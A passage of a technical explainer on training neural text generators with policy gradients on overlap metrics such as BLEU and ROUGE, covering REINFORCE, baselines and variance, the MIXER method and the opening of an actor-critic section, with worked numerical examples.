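# Policy-gradient training of text generators on BLEU, ROUGE and similar scores: REINFORCE, actor-critic and self-critical methods

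## Why can BLEU and ROUGE not be used as an ordinary training loss?

Policy-gradient training teaches a text generator from a score on its finished output. The generator writes a translation, summary or image caption, a program scores the text, and training makes the words in it more or less likely according to the score. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards. Researchers began to apply it to neural text generators in earnest around 2015, mostly using BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr as scores. All four are overlap metrics, which count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference, meaning a text that a person wrote for the same input.

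Researchers already ranked finished systems by BLEU and ROUGE, so they naturally wanted to train on these metrics directly, but ordinary training cannot do this. A neural network learns by gradient descent. For each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), the training program calculates how a slight change in the weight would affect the loss, a measure of error, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires a loss that responds to slight changes in the weights, and BLEU and ROUGE do not respond to them because of how a generator produces text.

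### How a generator writes

A generator writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network takes in the source (a sentence, a document or an image) together with the tokens written so far, and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text *y* for a source *x* is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

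Here θ stands for the weights and *T* for the number of tokens.

Some rule still has to pick a token at each step. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one every time, which is fast but short-sighted. Suppose the network gives "the" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "a" 0.4, but the best continuation after "the" has probability 0.3 and the best one after "a" has 0.9. Greedy decoding commits to "the" and ends with a text of probability 0.18, although a text of probability 0.36 was there to be found. Beam search avoids some of these mistakes by keeping the *k* most probable partial texts at every step. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, put its usual benefit at one or two BLEU points and its cost at *k* times the computing. The captioning model of Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence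 Training for Image Captioning*, gained one point, from 28.6 to 29.6. (BLEU runs from 0 to 1, but most papers multiply it by 100, as *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) notes.)

However, the most probable output is not always the one with the highest score. Every added token lowers an output's probability, so beam search tends to produce short outputs. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), correcting for length and penalising untranslated parts of the source raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 on an English–French development set, without changing the network's weights.

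### What ordinary training minimises

Standard training uses none of these decoding rules. It goes through the reference position by position and looks up how much probability the network gives to the next reference token when the preceding reference tokens serve as context. The cross-entropy loss adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

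The asterisk marks the reference. A reference token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. A slight change in the weights slightly changes the probabilities and therefore the loss, so there is always a gradient to follow. Researchers also call this procedure maximum-likelihood training or teacher forcing.

Ranzato and colleagues had two objections to training a network only to predict the next word of a human-written text. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that the network continues human-written prefixes in training but has to continue its own at test time, including any mistakes. Because it isn't trained to continue from mistakes, errors can accumulate.

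A simple fix is to feed the network some of its own tokens during training and keep the reference as the target, but once the network's text differs from the reference, the reference no longer supplies the right next word. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has so far written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the network to write "walk" a second time.

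The extent of the harm from exposure bias is less settled than the 2015 literature suggests. Researchers can now measure it, at least when a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". *DistillLens* (2026) uses excess accumulated error, which compares the student's total divergence from the teacher over the first *l* tokens when the student continues its own text, R(*l*), with the total when every prefix comes from the teacher, *l*ε(*l*).

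$$\mathrm{ExAccErr}(l) = \frac{R(l) - l\,\varepsilon(l)}{l\,\varepsilon(l)} \times 100\%$$

A value of 0% means the student's own prefixes do not increase the divergence, and 100% means they double it. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) plotted the gap between two such totals for a student that handles both images and text, using 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens. The gap widened as the text grew longer.

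So the mismatch exists in current models, but divergence from a teacher doesn't measure how many bad sentences they produce. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which text models may have suffered little from the mismatch, but reports a considerable drop in quality for a model that writes audio tokens. That drop probably overstates the problem, since the comparison model received the correct prefix at every step, which would help any model. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) is more pessimistic and cites theory in which the bound on error grows faster than linearly, though a bound describes the worst case rather than the usual one. For text, exposure bias alone seems a weak reason to give up cross-entropy.

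The other, stronger complaint is that cross-entropy scores single tokens, whereas people who evaluate a system score whole texts. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* adds that incorrect outputs never occur in training, so training doesn't teach the network to prefer a nearly right translation to a hopeless one. For example, if the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", the loss at the fifth position depends only on the probability of "the". The loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "a", which would make a good sentence, or to "piano", which would not.

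### What the scores count

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002, was meant to measure how closely the output of a translation system matches human translations over a whole test set. It works with n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive tokens. For each *n* from 1 to 4 it takes the precision *p*ₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The count is clipped: an n-gram earns credit at most as often as the reference contains it, so "the the the" cannot collect three matches from a reference with one "the". BLEU-4, the usual version, is then

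$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

with *r* the length of the reference and *c* that of the candidate. The second factor is a geometric mean. The first is the brevity penalty, and BLEU needs it because a system can get high precision by writing very little. The fragment "the cat sat on" has four perfect precisions against "the cat sat on the mat", and only the brevity penalty pulls its score down, to 0.607.

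ROUGE does a similar job for summaries. In 2004 Lin, in *ROUGE*, gave cost as the motive: even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of that period's main summarisation contest would take over 3,000 hours of work. A summary ought to cover what human summarisers thought important, so ROUGE-N measures recall, the number of matching n-grams divided by the number of n-grams in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the reference length gives recall, dividing by the candidate length gives precision, and the balanced combination of the two is

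$$\text{ROUGE-L F1} = \frac{2 \times \mathrm{LCS}}{c + r}$$

Lin used the reference "police killed the gunman" to show why word order matters. The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one two-word sequence with it, so ROUGE-2 rates them equal. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. Seventeen years later, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues still described ROUGE as the default metric in summarisation in *SummEval*.

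*METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) is a translation score designed to agree with human judges on individual sentences. It matches words between the two texts if they are identical, share a stem or are synonyms, then combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 10*PR*/(*R* + 9*P*), a mean weighted heavily towards recall. It lowers the result by up to half if the matched words are scattered across many separate chunks.

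CIDEr scores image captions against several references per image. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed it to measure whether a caption resembles what most people would write, rather than whether people like it. Each caption becomes a list of weighted n-gram counts, with less weight on n-grams common to many images. The score is the average cosine similarity (the closeness in direction of two such lists) between the candidate and the references, averaged again over *n* from 1 to 4. They foresaw that people would optimise the metric and get bad captions with high scores. To make this harder, they introduced CIDEr-D, which clips the counts of repeated n-grams and lowers the score when the candidate's length differs from that of the references. Rennie and colleagues trained on CIDEr-D. Captioning papers still report CIDEr, for instance *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene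 Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

All these metrics can easily distinguish a good caption from an absurd one, but training requires finer distinctions because it compares outputs of similar quality. Vedantam and colleagues tested metrics on pairs of machine-written captions for the same image. BLEU-4 identified the caption closer to the human consensus 63.6% of the time and CIDEr 72.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

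### Four candidates for one reference

Comparing four candidates with the reference "the cat sat on the mat" shows what a generator would learn from such scores.

| | Candidate | LCS | ROUGE-L F1 | Precisions *p*₁ to *p*₄ | BLEU-4, unsmoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the cat sat on a mat | 5 | 0.833 | 5/6, 3/5, 2/4, 1/3 | 0.537 |
| B | the dog sat on the mat | 5 | 0.833 | 5/6, 3/5, 2/4, 1/3 | 0.537 |
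| C | the cat sat on the mat and the | 6 | 0.857 | 6/8, 5/7, 4/6, 3/5 | 0.680 |
| D | a cat lay on a rug | 2 | 0.333 | 2/6, 0/5, 0/4, 0/3 | 0 |

BLEU and ROUGE give B, which is false, the same score as A, which is true. A changes an article and B changes the animal, but both metrics count one wrong word out of six in each. METEOR also ties them, at 0.81, if only identical words count as matches. CIDEr would probably score A higher, because "cat" is rarer across captions than "the", but rarity is only a rough proxy for importance, and neither rarity nor importance indicates truth. The section "Does the text stay faithful to its source?" covers whether training on these scores produces false content.

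C scores higher than A and B despite its broken ending, because it contains the whole reference and the two stray words at the end lower its score less than one wrong word in the middle lowers theirs. On recall alone, the form of ROUGE-L used in the summarisation contest, C would get a perfect 1. BLEU has a separate penalty for texts that are too short, but texts that are too long lose only precision. Even the length factor in CIDEr-D lowers the score by only about 5% for two surplus words.

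When a generator's output differs from the reference, as it usually does, ROUGE-L F1 can favour extra words at the end, even if they break the sentence. Adding one more token raises the expected score whenever the token's chance of lengthening the common subsequence is greater than half the current score. At a score of 0.4, the break-even chance is 20%, which a frequent word such as "the" or "of" may well exceed. A clean copy of the reference would still score 1 on both metrics in the table. The evidence that trained models exploit this weakness in ROUGE-L is in "Does the text stay readable?".

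D has a BLEU score of zero, the same as a sentence with no correct words. It shares two words with the reference but no two-word sequence, and the geometric mean is zero if any of the four precisions is zero. This hardly matters over a whole test set, since some sentence will contain a four-word match, but policy-gradient methods usually score one sentence at a time. Smoothing fixes the problem by replacing zero counts with small positive values. Adding one to the matched and total counts for sequences of two or more words raises D's score to 0.230, while replacing each zero match count with 0.1 raises it to 0.049.

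Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, tested seven smoothing techniques. All seven brought the metric closer to human judgement of single sentences, raising the rank correlation for translation into English from 0.165 without smoothing to between 0.224 and 0.236. But when they tuned translation systems on the smoothed scores, the choice of technique made little difference, and in the smaller set-up tuning without smoothing worked just as well. Those systems chose from lists of 100 candidate translations, which presumably contain fewer complete failures than free samples from a neural network.

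*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* replaced BLEU in training with a score called GLEU, which pools all sequences of one to four tokens, computes precision and recall, and takes the smaller of the two. D then scores 0.111 instead of zero. A and B still tie at 0.611, and C still scores highest at 0.692.

### From a staircase to a slope

Suppose a generator has written "the cat sat on" and the next token will be either "the", with probability *q*, or "a", with probability 1 − *q*. In both cases "mat" is certain to follow. When *q* is 0.55, greedy decoding produces the reference and ROUGE-L is 1. If a small change in the weights raises *q* to 0.56, the text and the score stay the same. The score remains 1 until *q* drops below 0.5, where the output changes to candidate A and the score falls to 0.833. The score is therefore a step function of the weights, with a gradient that is zero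 on the steps and undefined at the edges. This means the gradient doesn't indicate that raising *q* from 0.45 to 0.49 is progress. Any score of a finished text has the same problem, whatever its formula, because it depends on discrete tokens, which can't change gradually.

Now let the generator draw the fifth token at random according to its probabilities. The average score over many draws is *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0.833, or 0.833 + 0.167*q*. This rises steadily with *q*, and *q* itself varies smoothly with the weights. The staircase has become a slope. In general, the quantity to maximise is the expected reward,

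$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\; r(y, y^*)$$

where the sum runs over all possible texts and *r* is the score of each one against the reference. The score of any particular text is a fixed number. The weights enter only through the probabilities, which have gradients, so *r* can be any score whatever.

In reinforcement learning terms, the generator is a policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, and choosing a token is an action. The score is the reward, which arrives only when the text is complete. Ranzato and colleagues saw this set-up as an answer to both of their complaints, since the policy trains on prefixes it generated itself and the objective is the evaluation metric. The fit is imperfect because expected reward is an average over random samples, while the finished system will usually decode greedily or with beam search. A policy that maximises a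 metric also takes on the metric's faults, including giving A and B the same score.

The remaining obstacle is the size of the sum, which has between 10⁴⁰ and 10¹²⁰ terms for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words. Practical methods therefore estimate its gradient from a few sampled texts, and the basic method for this is REINFORCE. A policy with random weights would almost never produce a text that earns any reward, so Ranzato and colleagues, Rennie and colleagues and *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* all start from a network already trained with cross-entropy.

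## How does REINFORCE learn from a score, and how is its noise reduced?

REINFORCE estimates the gradient of the expected reward from texts sampled from the policy. Williams (1992) derived this estimator in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* for small networks whose units switch on and off at random. It also works for text generators because it requires only samples from the policy and the gradient of each sample's log-probability.

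### From the expected reward to an update

In the expected reward *J*, the sum over all possible texts of probability times score, only the probabilities depend on the weights θ, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_{y} r(y, y^*)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Sampling can't estimate this sum yet. If a program draws texts from the policy and averages some quantity over them, it estimates a sum in which every term carries the factor *p*, and that factor has disappeared. The rule for differentiating a logarithm brings it back. The gradient of log *p* is the gradient of *p* divided by *p*, so ∇*p* equals *p* ∇log *p*, and

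$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y, y^*)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(y, y^*)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own texts, so a single sampled text *y* already gives an estimate of it. The probability of a text is a product over tokens, which makes its logarithm a sum:

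$$\hat{g} = r(y, y^*) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The policy writes a text by sampling each token from its predicted probabilities, and a program scores the text against the reference. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in a neural network, then finds the direction in weight space that would make this text more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction by an amount proportional to the score. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples is the true gradient, but the estimate from any single sample may point in a very different direction.

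REINFORCE is an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline *b*, so the baseline was part of the method from the start. Williams proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that it is proportional to this gradient if all weights share one learning rate. A second proof covers episodes of several steps with one reward at the end, as when a generator receives a BLEU score for a finished sentence.

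### The update for a single word

The last layer of the network produces one raw number, a logit, for every word in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If *L* is the negative expected reward, a loss to minimise, then the REINFORCE estimate of its gradient with respect to the logits *z*ₜ at step *t* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} \approx (r - b)\,\big(p_t - \mathbf{1}_{y_t}\big)$$

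Here *p*ₜ is the list of predicted probabilities, and the bold 1 is a list with a one at the sampled word and zeros everywhere else. The cross-entropy gradient has the same form:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = p_t - \mathbf{1}_{y^*_t}$$

Cross-entropy training moves the policy towards the reference word with full weight every time. REINFORCE instead treats the word the policy sampled as if it were the right answer, so Ranzato and colleagues describe that word as a surrogate target. REINFORCE multiplies the update by the advantage (the reward minus the baseline), which makes the sampled word less likely if the text scored below the baseline.

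Suppose the policy has written "the cat sat on" and gives the next word a probability of 0.6 for "the", 0.3 for "a" and 0.1 for "piano". It draws "a", finishes with "mat" and gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.833. With a baseline of 0.714, the advantage is 0.119. The table shows how each method would change the logits, before multiplication by the learning rate.

| | "the" | "a" | "piano" |
|---|---|---|---|
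| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy, reference word "the" | +0.400 | −0.300 | −0.100 |
| REINFORCE, sampled word "a" | −0.071 | +0.083 | −0.012 |

This sample moves the policy away from the reference word because the sentence as a whole beat the baseline. The average update over all three possible draws is +0.040, −0.030 and −0.010, a tenth of the cross-entropy update. The tenth is the probability of "the" (0.6) times how much more reward it earns than the other words (0.167). So REINFORCE learns to prefer "the" in the long run, but how strongly it raises a good word's probability depends on how often the policy already chooses that word.

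Like cross-entropy, the reward doesn't distinguish between the two wrong words. "The cat sat on piano mat" has the same ROUGE-L and BLEU scores as "the cat sat on a mat".

### Where the noise comes from

At each update, Ranzato and colleagues sampled one text per source from at least 10⁴⁰ possible texts. The true gradient is an average over all of those texts, and two samples for the same source can produce quite different parameter changes.

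A sentence also gets only one reward, so all its words share the credit or the blame. Suppose the model describes a cat as "the dog sat on the mat". The sentence scores 0.833, and with a baseline of 0.714 REINFORCE makes "dog" more likely along with the five correct words. It takes many samples to show that sentences with "cat" in that position score higher. Williams found the version with one reward per episode especially slow and attributed this to the even spreading of credit. Current methods still spread credit this way. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that a widely used descendant of REINFORCE gives every token of a text the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end. If a task also had rewards along the way, training could ignore those that came before a given token, since the token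 can't have influenced them, but a single final BLEU score leaves no earlier rewards to ignore.

Overlap scores cause a further problem because they are never negative. Without a baseline, every sampled text that scores above zero becomes more likely, though bad texts gain less than good ones. The updates are still correct on average, because probabilities sum to one and the good texts' larger gains push the bad ones down. But training uses a limited number of samples, so the actual updates may not match that average. Williams compared the resulting path to a biased random walk, in which a unit with two possible outputs, both with positive rewards, can settle permanently on the worse one. A few unlucky draws make the worse output more likely, so it is sampled more often and its probability rises further.

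Noise also grows with length. The estimate contains a sum with one random term per token. Each term averages zero whatever the preceding tokens were, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. If every word contributes equally, a 20-word sentence has twice the variance of a 10-word sentence with the same reward. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, describe this growth as a random walk multiplied by the final reward. They trained language models on mathematics problems with answers of up to 8,192 tokens, and several standard methods improved for hundreds of steps before the gradient surged and the scores fell. Sentence-level BLEU training involves far shorter texts, so the problem is less severe there.

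### Why a baseline leaves the average unchanged

The reward for a sampled text equals the policy's average reward plus a deviation from it. Only the deviation shows which texts are better. The average makes every sampled text more likely, regardless of quality, and these effects cancel out over many samples. Subtracting the average from the reward therefore removes noise without losing any signal.

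The proof takes one line. Suppose *b* doesn't depend on the sampled text. Its contribution to the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \big] = b \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all texts add up to one whatever the weights are, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

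The baseline may depend on the source, the weights or other samples for the same source. By the same argument applied to each token, it may also depend on the words already written, but not on the word the policy is about to draw. A baseline that uses the sampled text's own reward can break this rule. If *b* equals that reward, for example, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

The proof also assumes that the texts come from the policy in training, which is no longer quite true of large systems. Current language-model training typically uses one program to generate texts and another to compute gradients, as Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights, and the generating program may also run an older version of the policy. The standard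 correction weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the policy in training to its probability under the policy that generated it. The proof still holds with exact ratios, but practitioners usually cap them to prevent extreme weights, and adding a constant to all rewards then changes the expected gradient. Han and Hu remove this effect by also subtracting the average of the weighted log-probability gradients. The early experiments with BLEU and ROUGE didn't have this problem because they sampled from the current policy.

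### The four candidates with and without a baseline

The four candidate sentences from the previous section show how much a baseline can help. Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.833 for A and B, 0.857 for C and 0.333 for D, with a mean of 0.714. Suppose a policy chooses among whole sentences with a single softmax and gives each a probability of 0.25. After it draws a sentence, the update moves that sentence's logit by 0.75 times the advantage and each of the other three logits by 0.25 times the advantage in the opposite direction.

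| Sampled sentence | Its own logit, no baseline | Its own logit, baseline 0.714 | D's logit, no baseline | D's logit, baseline 0.714 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.625 | +0.089 | −0.208 | −0.030 |
| B | +0.625 | +0.089 | −0.208 | −0.030 |
| C | +0.643 | +0.107 | −0.214 | −0.036 |
| D | +0.250 | −0.286 | +0.250 | −0.286 |

The average change to D's logit is −0.095 with or without the baseline, as the proof requires. Without the baseline, D's logit rises by 0.25 every time the policy draws D, even though D is by far the worst of the four sentences. With the baseline, D's logit falls whichever sentence the policy draws.

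The sum of the variances of the four logit changes measures the noise. The gradient of a sampled sentence's log-probability with respect to the logits has a squared length of 0.75. The mean squared reward is 0.559, and the true gradient, (0.030, 0.030, 0.036, −0.095), has a squared length of 0.012. Without a baseline, the total variance is therefore 0.75 × 0.559 − 0.012, or about 0.407. With the baseline, the variance of the rewards (0.0485) replaces their mean square, and the total falls to about 0.024.

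The baseline thus reduces the variance by a factor of about 17. Without it, achieving the same variance would require averaging about 17 samples instead of using one. The typical size of the noise falls from nearly six times the length of the true gradient to about 1.4 times.

How much a baseline helps depends on how high the rewards are compared with their spread. Here three of the four candidates score above 0.8, so most of each reward is the common part that carries no information. If most samples scored close to zero, there would be little to subtract.

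### Which baseline is best?

The mean is a natural choice, but it doesn't always minimise the variance. Write *s* for ∇log *p* of the sampled text. The true gradient doesn't depend on *b*, so minimising the variance means minimising the average squared length of (*r* − *b*)*s*. Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\, r\, \lVert s \rVert^2 \big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\, \lVert s \rVert^2 \big]}$$

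This is a weighted mean reward in which texts with large gradients count for more. *DORA* (2026), a paper on a large-scale training system, writes it as the ordinary mean plus a correction for the link between reward and gradient size, and describes the correction as generally impractical to compute for text. Computing it would require measuring the gradient separately for each sample.

For a softmax over whole sentences, the squared length of the gradient of log *p* with respect to the logits is 1 − 2*p* plus the sum of all squared probabilities, where *p* is the probability of the sampled sentence. With four equally likely candidates, it is 0.75 for each, so the mean reward is the optimal baseline. If the policy instead gives A a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the squared length is 0.12 for A and 1.32 for each of the others. The optimal baseline is then 0.702, and the mean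 reward is 0.786. The variance is 0.258 without a baseline, 0.025 with the mean reward and 0.022 with the optimal baseline, so the mean achieves nearly all of the possible reduction in this example.

When there are only two options, the optimal baseline removes the noise completely. Dayan worked out this case in 1990, according to *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2013, first published in 2001). His baseline multiplies each option's reward by the probability of the other option and adds the results. Suppose the policy chooses between "the", with probability 0.55 and reward 1, and "a", with probability 0.45 and reward 0.833. Without a baseline, the logit of "the" rises by 0.45 if the policy draws "the" and falls by 0.458 if it draws "a", whereas the true gradient is only 0.041. With Dayan's baseline of 0.908, the logit rises by 0.041 whichever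 word the policy draws. With the mean reward of 0.925 as the baseline, it rises by 0.034 or 0.050. Williams reported that in Dayan's simulations the optimal baseline converged only slightly faster than the mean.

Weaver and Tao proved that the average reward is the best constant baseline in tasks that go on indefinitely and give later rewards nearly full weight. Their proof doesn't cover text generation, where a sentence ends and gets one score. For text, the average reward is a good approximation of the best constant baseline, but without a general proof.

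Interest in the exact optimal baseline has revived with large language models. In *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) assumed that all tokens contribute about equally to the squared gradient. The optimal baseline is then the mean reward weighted by text length, which takes almost no extra computation. They compared it with a method that subtracts the plain mean and also divides by the spread of the rewards. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model trained with the length-weighted mean got 68.5% right on the first attempt, against 68.0% for the other method. On the 2025 problems it got 50.0%, against 50.2%, so the results are weak evidence for either method.

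Li and colleagues measured the gradients and found that the length assumption was wrong. Answers of equal length had very different squared gradients, and among answers to the same problem, longer ones tended to have smaller gradients. Their own baseline changes from token to token and uses probabilities the model has already computed. Its best score on the 2025 problems was 30.3, compared with 27.3 for length weighting and 25.3 for the method with the plain mean. But on three of the four benchmarks in the same experiment, length weighting beat another baseline, which weighted whole answers by their estimated gradients, so more accurate weights didn't consistently produce better models. All these tasks reward a correct final answer to a mathematics problem, so the differences may not carry over to 20-word translations scored with BLEU.

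A baseline affects more than variance. The variance depends only on how far *b* is from the optimum, so for the four equally likely candidates, baselines of 0 and 1.43 are equally noisy. Yet a baseline of 0 makes every sampled sentence more likely, while 1.43 makes every one less likely. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that such pairs lead to different learning. With low baselines, the policy settled early on whatever it had sampled, while with high ones it kept trying alternatives. In a problem with three options that had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, some runs with the minimum-variance baseline settled on the second-best option, whereas all runs with a baseline 0.5 higher found the best.

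Their proofs of failure concern tiny problems rather than language, and a variant called natural policy gradient, which enlarges the update for rarely chosen options. For ordinary policy gradients, they proved convergence in a two-option problem. Still, the failure result is a reason not to worry much about the gap between the mean and the minimum-variance baseline, because as a policy improves, its good options tend to have small gradients, which puts the mean above that baseline, on the safer side. The example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 has the same pattern.

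### MIXER: REINFORCE on real text

Even with a baseline, Ranzato and colleagues could never get REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from random weights. Their vocabularies had roughly 10,000 words or more, and an untrained policy gives every word about the same probability. A trained language model on one of their datasets was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 50 equally likely words. As in the small example with "the" and "a", the expected pull towards the right word is proportional to the policy's probability of choosing it, which helps explain the failure. At a probability of one in 10,000, the pull would be 6,000 times weaker, relative to cross-entropy, than at 0.6.

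The MIXER method (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce) begins with 20 to 25 epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary cross-entropy training. REINFORCE then trains only the last words of each sentence, two for headlines and captions and three for translations, while cross-entropy continues to train the words before them. Every five epochs, REINFORCE extends to another two or three words, until it covers the whole sentence. With a maximum of 15 words and steps of two, this takes about eight stages, or 40 epochs.

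This schedule limits the noise in the early stages. When the policy chooses only the last two words, there are about 10⁸ possible endings, compared with 10⁴⁰ or more possible whole texts, and the random sum in the gradient estimate has only two terms. Each sample also starts from a reference prefix, so the policy doesn't have to reach a sensible ending from scratch. However, the early stages do little to reduce exposure bias, because most of the prefix is still human-written.

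For the baseline, Ranzato and colleagues trained a linear regressor, a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's hidden state, to predict the final reward at each step. The hidden state summarises the source and the words so far but not the word the policy is about to draw, so the baseline doesn't bias the gradient. Unlike a single average, it can also vary with the difficulty of the source and the quality of the words so far. They didn't pass the regressor's errors back into the main network, to avoid a loop in which the policy changes to make its own rewards easier to predict.

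They tested MIXER on three tasks with small recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and carry a summary forward:

- writing a headline from the first sentence of a news article, with about 179,000 training pairs from the Gigaword corpus and ROUGE-2 recall as the reward
- translating subtitles of TED talks from German to English, with about 153,000 sentences from the IWSLT 2014 evaluation campaign and BLEU as the reward
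- captioning about 80,000 training images from the MSCOCO collection, also with BLEU.

The table gives test scores under greedy decoding for MIXER and three methods that train without the metric. "Own words fed back" is the simple fix for exposure bias described in the previous section. "Blended words" feeds the model a weighted mixture of its most probable words, which keeps the whole computation differentiable.

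| Task and metric | Cross-entropy | Own words fed back | Blended words | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| German–English, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

MIXER had the best score on every task, with gains over cross-entropy of 3.2, 3.0 and 1.4 points. The translation gain is limited evidence for REINFORCE, because feeding back the network's own words achieved 2.4 of the 3.0 points without using BLEU in training. The headline-generation result is better evidence for training on the metric, because both alternatives scored below plain cross-entropy on that task.

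MIXER with greedy decoding also beat the other methods on two of the three tasks, even when they used beam search, and ran several times faster. Beam search still improved MIXER's output, even though MIXER had been trained on the metric.

On headlines, Ranzato and colleagues also trained MIXER with BLEU as the reward and scored every version on both metrics.

| Headline training | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
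|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| MIXER with ROUGE-2 as reward | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| MIXER with BLEU as reward | 15.1 | 9.32 |

Each version did best on the metric it was trained on. Training on BLEU improved both scores, but training on ROUGE-2 pushed BLEU well below the cross-entropy level. Length is the likely reason, since extra words don't reduce ROUGE-2 recall but do lower BLEU. Ranzato and colleagues took the comparison as support for training on whichever metric the evaluation uses. It also shows that a three-point gain on one overlap metric can come with a loss on another, so such a gain doesn't by itself mean that the headlines got better.

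Later work kept the cross-entropy start but dropped the gradual schedule. Rennie and colleagues first used the schedule for captioning, but found that it brought little or no benefit on MSCOCO and trained their later models on whole captions from the first REINFORCE epoch. Hao and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the usual procedure for today's language models. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) still learns from one sample at a time when training language models that act as agents, and it has no second network to predict rewards. Ranzato and colleagues left to future work a more thorough search than a single sample provides and a better estimate of the average reward, since poor estimates can slow learning.

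## What does a learned critic add?

A baseline reduces the noise in REINFORCE, but each update still depends on the score of one sampled text. Actor-critic methods keep the policy, called the actor, and add a second network, the critic, which predicts the reward that a partial text will eventually receive. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained translation models this way with BLEU as the reward. They used the critic's predictions in place of the actual score to update the actor, whereas MIXER only subtracted its linear baseline's predictions from that score.

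### The value of a word

The critic estimates a value for each possible next word *a*. This is the reward the policy can expect from that point on if it writes *a* and then continues by sampling:

$$Q(a \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1}, \dots, y_T \sim p_\theta}\Big[\, \sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r_\tau \;\Big|\; y_t = a \Big]$$

Here *r*_τ is the reward for the word at step τ. If the only reward is a score for the finished text, all the others are zero. The policy gradient theorem expresses the gradient of the expected reward in terms of these values:

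$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\Big[\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{a} \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(a \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)\; Q(a \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \Big]$$

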